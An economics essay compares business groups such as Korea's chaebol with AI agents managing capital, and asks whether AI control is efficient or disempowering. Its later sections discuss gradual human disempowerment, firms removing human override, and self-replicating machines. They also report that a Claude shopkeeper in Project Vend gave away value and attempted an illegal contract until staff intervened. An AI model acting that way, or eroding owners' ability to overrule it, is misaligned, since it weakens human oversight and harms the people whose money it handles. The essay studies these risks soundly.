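Almeida and Wolfenzon conclude that governments may need to discourage groups directly. That advice is risky for a government that doesn't know how well its country protects investors. Breaking up the group raises output from 1.2 to 1.6 at 50%, but cuts it in half at 30%. A government that can raise investor protection far enough doesn't need to break up groups.

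### Korean firms outside the chaebol

Almeida and Wolfenzon had only anecdotal evidence for their idea when they wrote their paper. According to press reports, small South Korean firms could hardly borrow in the 1990s but found credit more easily after the government pressed the chaebol to shrink. Liu, Kim and Sung (2017) tested the idea in *Capital Allocation Efficiency of Firms Outside the Business Group*, using data on listed and unlisted Korean firms from 1987 to 2010.

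The researchers built an index of how strongly the thirty largest chaebol were present in each industry and year. It combines the chaebol firms' share of sales with the size of their groups, so it is highest where very large groups dominate. The highest value, set to 1, is for car-part sales in 1994, when five chaebol firms had about 95% of the market. The researchers judged that firms outside these chaebol were allocating capital well if those firms invested more in industries whose sales were growing faster.

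Before the 1997 crisis, firms outside the chaebol increased investment less in response to sales growth in industries where the chaebol were strong. In an industry without chaebol, sales growth 10 percentage points faster was associated with extra investment of about 0.5% of assets, compared with about 0.24% in an industry with an average chaebol presence. After the crisis, there was no significant link between chaebol strength and how outside firms' investment responded to growth.

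The result came mainly from the size of the groups' other businesses, not from their share of the market in question. This makes it less likely that causation ran the other way, with chaebol taking over growing markets because other firms had failed to invest. A chaebol is unlikely, for example, to have built more ships because independent car-parts dealers were investing too little. The combined market share of an industry's five largest firms, whether or not they belonged to groups, had no similar effect on smaller firms.

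A shortage of finance seems to explain at least part of the link, which appeared only in industries where firms had few physical assets to offer as collateral or earned little cash of their own. But this doesn't show that groups deprived outsiders of finance by keeping capital inside, as the model describes. Liu and colleagues point out that Korean banks also preferred affiliates because sister firms guaranteed their loans, large groups had political connections, and the government was unlikely to let those groups fail. The index can't be used to separate these advantages from the effects of the groups' own use of capital.

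The study provides solid evidence that firms outside the chaebol did worse, but it doesn't confirm the model's prediction that the economy as a whole would lose. With all firms combined, chaebol strength had no significant relationship with how well investment followed growth. Chaebol firms may have responded more to growth where chaebol were strong, which would offset the damage to other firms, but that estimate wasn't significant either.

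Profits show a similar split. Before the crisis, when the index was one standard deviation higher, operating profits before depreciation were lower by 0.76% of assets at outside firms and higher by 1.95% of assets at chaebol firms. Cheaper capital could explain this, but so could market power. A chaebol that takes customers from smaller rivals would raise its own profits and lower theirs even if every firm could borrow on the same terms.

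The change after the crisis is weaker evidence than the pattern before it. The difference between the periods was significant only at the 10% level, and so much changed in South Korea at once that it is hard to attribute the difference to investor protection alone. Liu and colleagues classify investor protection as intermediate before the crisis and high after it. Without a period of low protection, when groups are supposed to help, they cannot test whether the cost is highest at intermediate protection.

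### Cash-rich rivals and entry in France

A group's money can also discourage competitors from entering a market. For example, a newcomer might have $5 million to cover its early losses. If the established firm cuts prices, both will lose $2 million a year. The newcomer can outlast a stand-alone incumbent with $3 million, but not an affiliate whose group has $50 million to support it. A newcomer who knows this may never enter, in which case the group doesn't have to spend anything.

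In *The Deep-Pocket Effect of Internal Capital Markets*, Boutin, Cestone and colleagues (2013) found that fewer firms entered French manufacturing industries where the incumbents' groups held a lot of cash, while more entered when the newcomers' own groups were rich. Group cash also affected which entrants survived their first years.

The second result makes the finding less damaging to groups. A cash-rich group is a barrier to a stand-alone newcomer, but it can also be the only competitor able to challenge another cash-rich group. Customers may then get lower prices even though independent entrepreneurs are shut out. As Liu and colleagues note, the French study examines entry and exit, not whether capital goes to the best projects, so it doesn't show whether the missing firms would have been better than the ones that stayed.

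The French evidence also suggests that good institutions don't remove this cost. France has strong courts and banks, but a newcomer there still can't easily borrow to survive a price war, because a lender can't know how long the war will last.

### Why groups may help early and hurt later

Better investor protection can leave a group's financial advantage intact. Groups also sell shares to outsiders, and a pyramid can sell shares in its firms at every level, so a law that reassures investors helps groups as well as their rivals.

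A rich family's advantage in raising money may lose its best use as outside finance improves. When outside finance is poor, a talented person with no money might agree to run a new affiliate for the family. Once she can raise money herself, she would rather own the firm. The family can still raise money easily but has fewer talented people to back. If it keeps raising money for weaker projects, it drives up the cost of capital for stand-alone firms. Their owners then earn less, save less and take longer to stop needing outside finance. In that case, a group that founded good firms when the country was poor could hold back good firms later, even if it behaves the same way.

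A group may also fail to adapt its affiliates to a richer economy. Hennigan (2025), in *Conglomerates, Liquidity Shocks, and Innovation-Led Growth*, models a group that suddenly runs short of cash. It can close an affiliate, leave it alone to do long-term research, or make it copy existing technology, which brings in money sooner but is worth less in the end. Copying pays well in a country far behind the world's best technology, so the group can keep most of its affiliates open by having them copy. As the country catches up, there is less to copy, and the group does better to close some affiliates and protect research at the rest.

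A group falls into what Hennigan calls a "coercion trap" when it keeps making affiliates copy after copying has stopped being worthwhile. It makes the opposite mistake, the "liquidation fallacy", when it closes affiliates that copying could still have saved. In the model, slow growth comes from rigid rules rather than from groups themselves, and a group that changed its rules in time would avoid both mistakes.

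However, the model's mathematics doesn't support Hennigan's result that the group closes the weakest firms, makes the middling ones copy and spares the best. In the model, a firm with twice the potential yields twice as much from every option, so the relative cost of raising a dollar by closing a firm or by making it copy is the same for every firm. The group should therefore use the cheaper method until it runs out. The shift from copying to closure still follows from the assumptions, but it would be sudden, not gradual. The model also contains no firms outside the group, so it can't show whether newcomers would have done the research that the group neglected.

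### How groups can keep institutions weak

Critics also accuse groups of deliberately using their power to keep courts, financial markets or competition weak. In *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment, and Growth*, Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2005) call this economic entrenchment and argue that a family's political influence depends on what it controls rather than what it owns.

If so, a pyramid multiplies influence along with control. In the chain of half-owned firms described earlier, a family needs $12.5 million of its own money to control a third-level firm with $100 million of equity. A minister who wants a factory in his district has to deal with that family, whoever owns the rest of the shares. Without the pyramid, the same $12.5 million would give the family control of a firm only a quarter as large. This cost depends on the wedge, unlike the cost in Almeida and Wolfenzon's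 model of capital allocation.

The earlier example of firm B shows how much a family could lose from better laws. When the law lets an owner divert half of B's revenue, the family builds B and ends up with $67.5 million. If a new law cuts diversion to 20%, a more talented entrepreneur can raise the money for B himself, and the family has only its $20 million from firm A. The family would therefore pay up to $47.5 million to stop the new law.

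The country would gain $26 million from the law, because the entrepreneur would create $56 million of value from B and the family would create only $30 million. But the entrepreneur has no money to lobby for it until he has built the firm. Firm A's minority shareholders would gain $17.5 million, but they are scattered, and each has little reason to pay for a campaign that benefits them all. The family opposes the law, and it is organized and has cash and an office in the capital.

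Rajan and Zingales (2003), in *The Great Reversals*, make a similar argument about established firms in general. A large firm can finance itself out of profits or borrow against its assets and reputation, so it gains much less from better accounting rules and courts than its potential competitors do. Rajan and Zingales therefore expect established firms to resist financial development, but to resist less when the country is open to foreign goods and capital.

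Their historical evidence shows that financial markets can shrink as well as grow. In 1913, the French stock market was worth about 78% of national output, twice the American figure of 39%. By 1980, the French figure had fallen to 9%, while the American one was 46%. France was much richer in 1980 than in 1913, so a shortage of skill or money can't explain the decline. Politics probably explains it, but France also went through two world wars and nationalized large companies during that period, and the established firms in this account were not necessarily part of business groups.

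A group that controls a bank can hold back competitors more directly, by refusing them loans or learning their plans from their loan applications. Even a bank that no group owns may favor group affiliates. Liu and colleagues reason that a bank that wants to spread its loans across industries will lend to independent firms in an industry without groups, because it has no alternative. If an affiliate with guarantees from its sister firms enters that industry, the bank can lend to the affiliate instead. Almeida and Wolfenzon add that banks can cause the same problem as groups if they make finance easier only for firms close to them.

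Where governments issue a fixed number of permits, groups can also keep competitors out by winning those permits themselves. In 1967, the economist R. K. Hazari reported to the Indian government that large business houses, above all Birla, had filed many applications for industrial licenses, which used up capacity that the government might have granted to others.

These arguments establish that groups have a motive to weaken institutions and some plausible means of doing so, but not how much weaker a country's institutions are because of its groups. Weak institutions encourage groups to form, and strong groups may in turn weaken institutions, so the two will appear together whichever effect is larger.

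### Groups that built institutions

Khanna and Yafeh use historical cases to argue that groups have been "paragons" in some circumstances and "parasites" in others. The founder of the Tata group, for instance, left money for what became the Indian Institute of Science, which opened in Bangalore in the early twentieth century. Its graduates could work for anyone, including Tata's competitors.

Indian history also counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument. If the leading families could write the rules, fewer of them should have dropped out of Khanna and Palepu's rankings of the fifty largest groups. But this turnover doesn't rule out a system that favors groups, because new families may have risen by winning the same favors from officials while independent firms still had little chance.

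A group's attitude toward an institution probably depends on who else can use it. An engineering school that costs $20 million may be worth $25 million to a group that needs engineers, so the group will build it even if other firms hire half the graduates. A public credit registry would mainly help outsiders borrow and compete with the group, because the group already knows its own affiliates and can guarantee their loans. The same family could therefore profit from both paying for a university and lobbying against a credit registry.

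The most persuasive examples of groups building institutions involve training and technology. They do little to show that groups would also support better disclosure, stronger rights for minority shareholders or easier entry for new firms, because the controlling family has more to lose from those changes.

### If the void is partly the group's own work

The institutional-voids defense is that business groups help their affiliates do without missing institutions. Because this defense takes the absence of those institutions as given, a group that helped keep an institution from developing would get credit for solving a problem it partly caused.

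Suppose business groups have blocked a credit registry in a country where their affiliates earn 8% on assets and stand-alone firms earn 5%, a premium of 3 percentage points. With the registry, both kinds of firms would earn 7%. Blocking it therefore raises affiliates' return by 1 point and lowers stand-alone firms' return by 2 points. A researcher who sees only the returns without the registry will count all 3 points as the benefit of belonging to a group.

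This mistake can happen without lobbying. If groups leave less capital for outside firms, those firms do worse, which raises the premium for group affiliates. The Korean profits before the crisis are as consistent with this explanation as with affiliates being better run.

A weaker form of the defense can survive this objection. A single family in a poor country didn't create the country's slow courts, and its affiliated firms may be right to rely on one another. But that justifies joining a group more easily than it justifies a system dominated by groups, because the groups together help maintain the conditions that can make each one a sensible response.

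In South Korea, the average of Liu and colleagues' index of chaebol strength was almost the same in 2010 (0.127) as in 1987 (0.132), despite the reforms in between. The index for the median industry fell to 0.035 in 2003 but rose to 0.079 by 2010, slightly above where it started. Over the same years, the harm chaebols did to outside firms' investment became undetectable. This suggests that better outside finance can protect other firms even if groups remain large, as the model of capital allocation predicts for countries with high investor protection.

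India's largest business groups seem to have grown mainly at the expense of other groups. Viral Acharya, a former deputy governor of the country's central bank, estimated in a 2023 study for the Brookings Institution that the five largest groups' share of non-financial assets rose from about 10% in 1991 to nearly 18% in 2021. The share of the next five fell from about 18% to less than 9%, so the ten together held roughly as much as before. Acharya partly blamed high tariffs and a government policy of favoring national champions. If he is right, thirty years of financial reform did not end the political advantages of size, and even a large group could lose market share to one with better access to the government.

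## Whether AI control over capital could be efficient for similar reasons

A family that controls a business group decides what to do with other people's money, and AI agents have begun to do the same. An AI agent is a program that can take a general instruction, such as "invest my savings cautiously", and carry it out in many steps with little supervision. If agents came to make most of the decisions about a country's capital while people still owned all of it, people might have lost influence over the economy, or they might only have delegated those decisions to better managers.

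Counting votes, the usual way to measure control over a firm, misses the control an AI agent can have. An investor who lets an agent run her portfolio keeps all her votes and profits, so formally there is no wedge between her control and her share of the profits. In practice the agent decides, and her influence depends on whether she can overrule or replace it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats delegation as disempowerment only when people lose the practical ability to challenge decisions and change goals, and have no realistic way to regain it.

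### The worry and the strongest reply

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI system tries to seize power. The paper holds that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their labor and spending. About 60% of American output goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and people lose influence both as workers and as customers.

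Kulveit and colleagues expect control over capital to shift to AI systems for a similar reason. They expect that firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers will eventually decide faster and better than firms where people check every choice, and that people won't be able to oversee work on that scale. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people still get richer from shares or government payments, but AI systems make a growing share of decisions, and growth depends less and less on what people want. In the extreme outcome, AI operations outbid people for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled, firms would have no reason to delegate decisions that people still made better.

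Tom Davidson, who writes about AI risk, gives the strongest efficiency-based reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and very capable AI can invest that income for them. Competition may push an owner to stop supervising her AI, but it gives her no reason to let the AI keep the money. If AI systems did earn a lot, governments could tax more than half of their income. Davidson also thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let aligned AI (AI that reliably serves human interests) make decisions could be "a grave mistake".

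Davidson's reply holds up better for humanity as a whole than for most individuals. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60 and owners get $40. If AI triples output and replaces all workers, owners get $300. People as a group still receive everything, but someone who owns no capital receives nothing unless the government or an owner pays her. Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital and that economic power would become much more concentrated.

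The reply also assumes that owners keep their property rights. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that this isn't certain once owners neither produce anything nor make decisions. He compared them to kings who nominally owned everything and ended up as figureheads. But several of those kings lost power to open rebellion, so the comparison doesn't show that owners would lose their property rights gradually and without noticing. A stronger reason for concern is that someone who lives only on investments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting those investments, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

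Davidson finds one version of the worry fairly plausible. In it, many AI companies compete, customers come to prefer systems that flatter them, and owners who insist on truthful systems slowly lose ground. This requires AI that serves its users imperfectly for a long time without openly working against them, and he doubts this would last.

### What would correspond to each void

Business groups are said to fill institutional voids, and the closest equivalents for AI are scarce expert attention, slow movement of money and costly contracts.

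The closest parallel between AI systems and business groups is that both can supply expert attention. Suppose a human analyst charges $5,000 to study a small firm that wants a loan, and the lender would earn $3,000 if the loan went well. The lender turns away every such firm without looking. If an AI system can do an equally good study for $50, the lender can consider them all. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make more tasks worth doing in this way, because they can read documents at almost no extra cost. In a country without credit ratings, such studies would fill an institutional void.

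AI also has an advantage over a group's internal labor market because the same system can work for several affiliates at once, whereas a manager sent to a new affiliate has to leave her old one. But copies of a system make the same mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that such errors don't average out. If a hundred lenders judge a sound firm independently, at least one will probably get it right, but if they all use the same model, one error can lead them all to reject it.

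The evidence on AI allocating money is more limited. JPMorgan tested eight AI agents that shifted money between stocks and bonds, according to Finance News Network's *JPMorgan Tests AI for Ambitious Capital Allocation*. In simulations covering two decades, the best agent beat a fixed portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic that may have been trained on text about those same years, so the simulations could overstate how predictable markets were. JPMorgan cautions that the results don't prove AI will keep outperforming.

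Stocks and bonds are also an easy case, because anyone can trade them in seconds. Speed alone wouldn't help firm B in the pyramid example, because outsiders stayed away for fear of diversion, and a better analyst would still advise them to stay away. An AI system could help more as B's manager. If outsiders could verify that it would keep diversion low, they would fund B themselves. But a family that can change the system's instructions can tell it to divert more, so the AI fills this void only if outsiders can check its instructions and stop the family from changing them.

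If AI agents can find suppliers, negotiate and monitor deliveries at little cost, affiliates have less reason to trade with each other, which could weaken the case for business groups. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that lower market costs will shrink firms, but unevenly, because shared records and governance requirements will keep some activities together. By contrast, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the economy can shift suddenly from many specialized firms to a few very large ones spanning many industries when it becomes cheaper to run different businesses together.

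Whether AI leads companies to buy more or make more themselves depends on which cost falls further, that of arranging purchases or that of coordinating production internally. Suppose arranging to buy a part costs $10 in search and bargaining, while coordinating its production inside the company costs $7. If AI cuts the cost of arranging the purchase to $3 and the cost of internal coordination to $4, the company should buy the part. If it cuts them to $6 and $1, the company should keep making it.

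Agents do not yet negotiate reliably in the cases where contracts matter most. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could write their own contracts and found that they performed poorly when the two sides' positions were unequal. The parts maker who has to buy a mold before the customer pays is in an unequal position. Even a well-written contract needs someone to enforce it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that agents make it cheaper to obtain work from outside the firm, but someone still has to take responsibility for the result.

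### Where the parallel fails

Even a family at the top of a long pyramid bears a small part of each affiliate's losses, but an AI system may hold no cash-flow rights at all. Such a system would neither lose money when an affiliate did nor profit from moving money to another firm. Researchers therefore could not use ownership stakes to predict its transfers, as they do for families.

An AI system's behavior depends on its training and instructions. Hadfield and Koh compare these to an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance what the system should do in every situation. An AI system can also shift value to others without gaining anything itself, as Anthropic found when it let a version of its model Claude run an office shop. Its instructions, quoted in Simon Willison's post on *Project Vend*, called it "the owner" and told it to make a profit. It still gave customers unwise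 discounts and free items, and Anthropic suspects this was partly because it had been trained to be helpful.

The company that supplies an agent can have much the same motive as a controlling family. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform provides, and warn that a platform may steer its agent's choices to serve the platform's interests. For example, a broker could collect more in fees if its agent trades too often, while the customer bears all the losses. This is closer to tunneling than anything the software would do for itself.

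AI may also take over where markets already work. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to appear first where people already hire human agents or use large digital platforms, such as real estate and job search. There, the agent replaces an existing service with a cheaper or better one. That can be efficient without being a response to an institutional void, just as French groups saved on hiring costs in a country with good institutions.

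More trade between AI agents could create an institutional void instead of filling one, because agents also need institutions that don't exist yet. Hadfield and Koh note that there is no general system for identifying and registering agents, and that existing liability rules don't fit them well. An agent without a lasting identity could cheat, disappear and return under another name, whereas a business family that cheats can lose the value of its name.

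### What AI agents have done with money so far

Retail investors have been among the first to let agents trade. *Scalable Capital To Allow AI Agents To Manage Investment Portfolios* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the Munich firm, which has more than a million customers, now lets clients link their accounts to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and have them carry out trades. *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the American chief executive at the brokerage Moomoo estimated that agents could execute about 20% of trading volume by the end of 2026. One 19-year-old investor told the newspaper that an agent had helped him turn $3,000 into $8,000 within months, but a single success in risky options trading is not evidence that agents invest well.

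Professional funds are starting to use AI agents too. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a new fund from the American firm Poesis. Its agents choose which large American stocks to trade and when, while people set limits and approve the trades. The founders have been investing their own money since August and plan to admit outside clients early next year. In an earlier test, teams of agents ran two strategies for a week without human involvement, and both strategies stayed within their mandates. A week is too short to show whether the agents could keep to those mandates through a market crash.

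Project Vend, in which an AI ran a shop, is more informative about running a business. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI shopkeeper, which had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most effective changes.

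Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic explains that the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. An owner who uses one copy of a model to supervise another has a problem similar to that of minority shareholders whose board consists of the founder's own executives.

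People kept control of the important decisions. The AI shopkeeper could collect payments but could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Staff also stopped an illegal contract for onions and took back control after the shopkeeper announced that an employee had won an election for chief executive. The system, which used 2025 models, still needed a great deal of human help, though later models may need less.

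None of these figures gives the share of capital under AI control, and trading volume is a poor substitute. An agent that buys and sells a $10,000 portfolio every trading day produces about $5 million of trades in a year (10,000 × 2 × 250), as much as an investor who buys $5 million of shares once and holds them. A measure of control would have to weight decisions by the capital involved and include a rule for cases like Poesis, where agents choose the trades but people approve them. People probably still have control if they reject one proposal in five, but their control is only nominal if they approve thousands without reading them.

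### Efficient choices can still cost people influence

The two readings are compatible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people gradually losing control through small, sensible decisions that each save time or money. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect firms to delegate to AI because it is profitable. Showing that each decision was efficient therefore doesn't refute either account.

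The strength of the pressure matters. Suppose people and AI systems each manage half of a country's capital, people earn 6% a year, AI systems earn 7%, and owners reinvest everything. After 30 years, people still manage 43%. If AI systems earn 11% instead, the human share falls to 20%. A small advantage would take generations to displace human managers through growth alone. Most of the shift would have to come from owners switching to AI managers, which they could do within months.

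Owners may also have good reason to stop checking their AI's decisions. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists the burden of human override as a friction in an economy of agents, alongside errors and delays. A firm that tries to reduce these frictions will tend to remove the people who could reverse its AI's decisions.

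Hadfield and Koh also describe an extreme theoretical case by Ely and Szentes, in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves more than they should, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from the others. The faulty machines spread until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on the market's imperfect identification, so it is more an argument for identifying agents well than a forecast.

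Even a transaction that creates value can leave some owners worse off, as it did firm A's minority shareholders in the pyramid example. The interests of people who own nothing need separate attention. Workers can put pressure on an owner today because a strike reduces output, but they would lose that leverage if AI did the work, however efficiently the AI invested the profits.

Citizens could lose leverage over the state for a similar reason. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI capital to one that is funded by oil and has little need for its citizens' work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. But Saudi Arabia illustrates the more relevant danger, because many of its citizens live comfortably but have very little say in how the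 country is run.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that governments can redistribute them. People would also keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. These rights are a safeguard where elections are fair, but they depend on the state responding to voters whose work it no longer needs, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would do.

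### Observations that could separate the readings

AI control over capital can be efficient and still reduce people's influence, so the most useful evidence shows which effect is larger in a particular place.

| What to observe | More consistent with sensible delegation | More consistent with lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI control is greatest | Where good human managers are scarce or expensive | Where good human managers are plentiful and do as well as AI |
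| What happens when human alternatives improve | Owners hand some decisions back to people | Owners keep the AI even when people would do better |
| What it costs to take control back | Little, even if many owners do it at once | More each year |
| Who receives the returns | The owners and a broad public | AI providers, a few owners or the AI operations themselves |
| What the rules do | Let owners dismiss an AI manager like any other | Protect AI managers from dismissal or inspection |

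The places where AI controls capital offer at best suggestive evidence about whether it fills institutional voids. Heavy use in a country with many good fund managers could mean that AI is better than they are, so researchers would have to compare results and costs. The early cases in Germany and the United States come from countries with well-developed financial markets, which is evidence against the void explanation but not against delegation in general.

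The case that AI control is efficient would be stronger if that control receded when human alternatives improved. Suppose a region trains many more loan officers and a human credit check becomes cheaper than an AI one. If lenders keep using AI anyway, they have some reason other than the price of the check, but it might only be habit or the expense of changing systems. Their continued use of AI would therefore prove little by itself, as would the survival of business groups after reform.

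The difficulty of revoking control is a better test, and a broker could measure it directly by suspending AI agents for a random half of willing customers for a month. If those customers manage about as well on their own or with a human adviser, they have lost little influence. This would only measure the difficulty for individuals, though. One firm can return to human analysts as long as other firms still employ some, but if every firm has dismissed them and nobody has trained new ones, returning could take years. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills once they foresee automation, so revoking control could become harder even before AI has taken over the work.

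At Poesis, people receive the returns and the AI keeps nothing. The fund will charge 1% of assets and 20% of profits, so if a $1 million investment gained $100,000, the managers would take about $30,000 of the gain and the client would keep about $70,000. Davidson's reply applies to these people as long as they can spend the proceeds as they like. It would apply less well if AI agents reinvested nearly everything in computing equipment and the owners could not withdraw their money.

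Rules may be the most important thing to watch, because entrenched business groups can help keep the institutions around them weak, and companies that profit from AI management would have a similar motive. One difficult case is legal personhood for AI agents, which Hadfield and Koh consider as a way to let people sue agents that harm them. An agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize. A reform meant to hold AI systems accountable could therefore give them property, but Davidson's argument relies on people owning the capital. A law could limit the danger by capping those assets at the size of likely claims and letting a human owner shut the agent down at any time.
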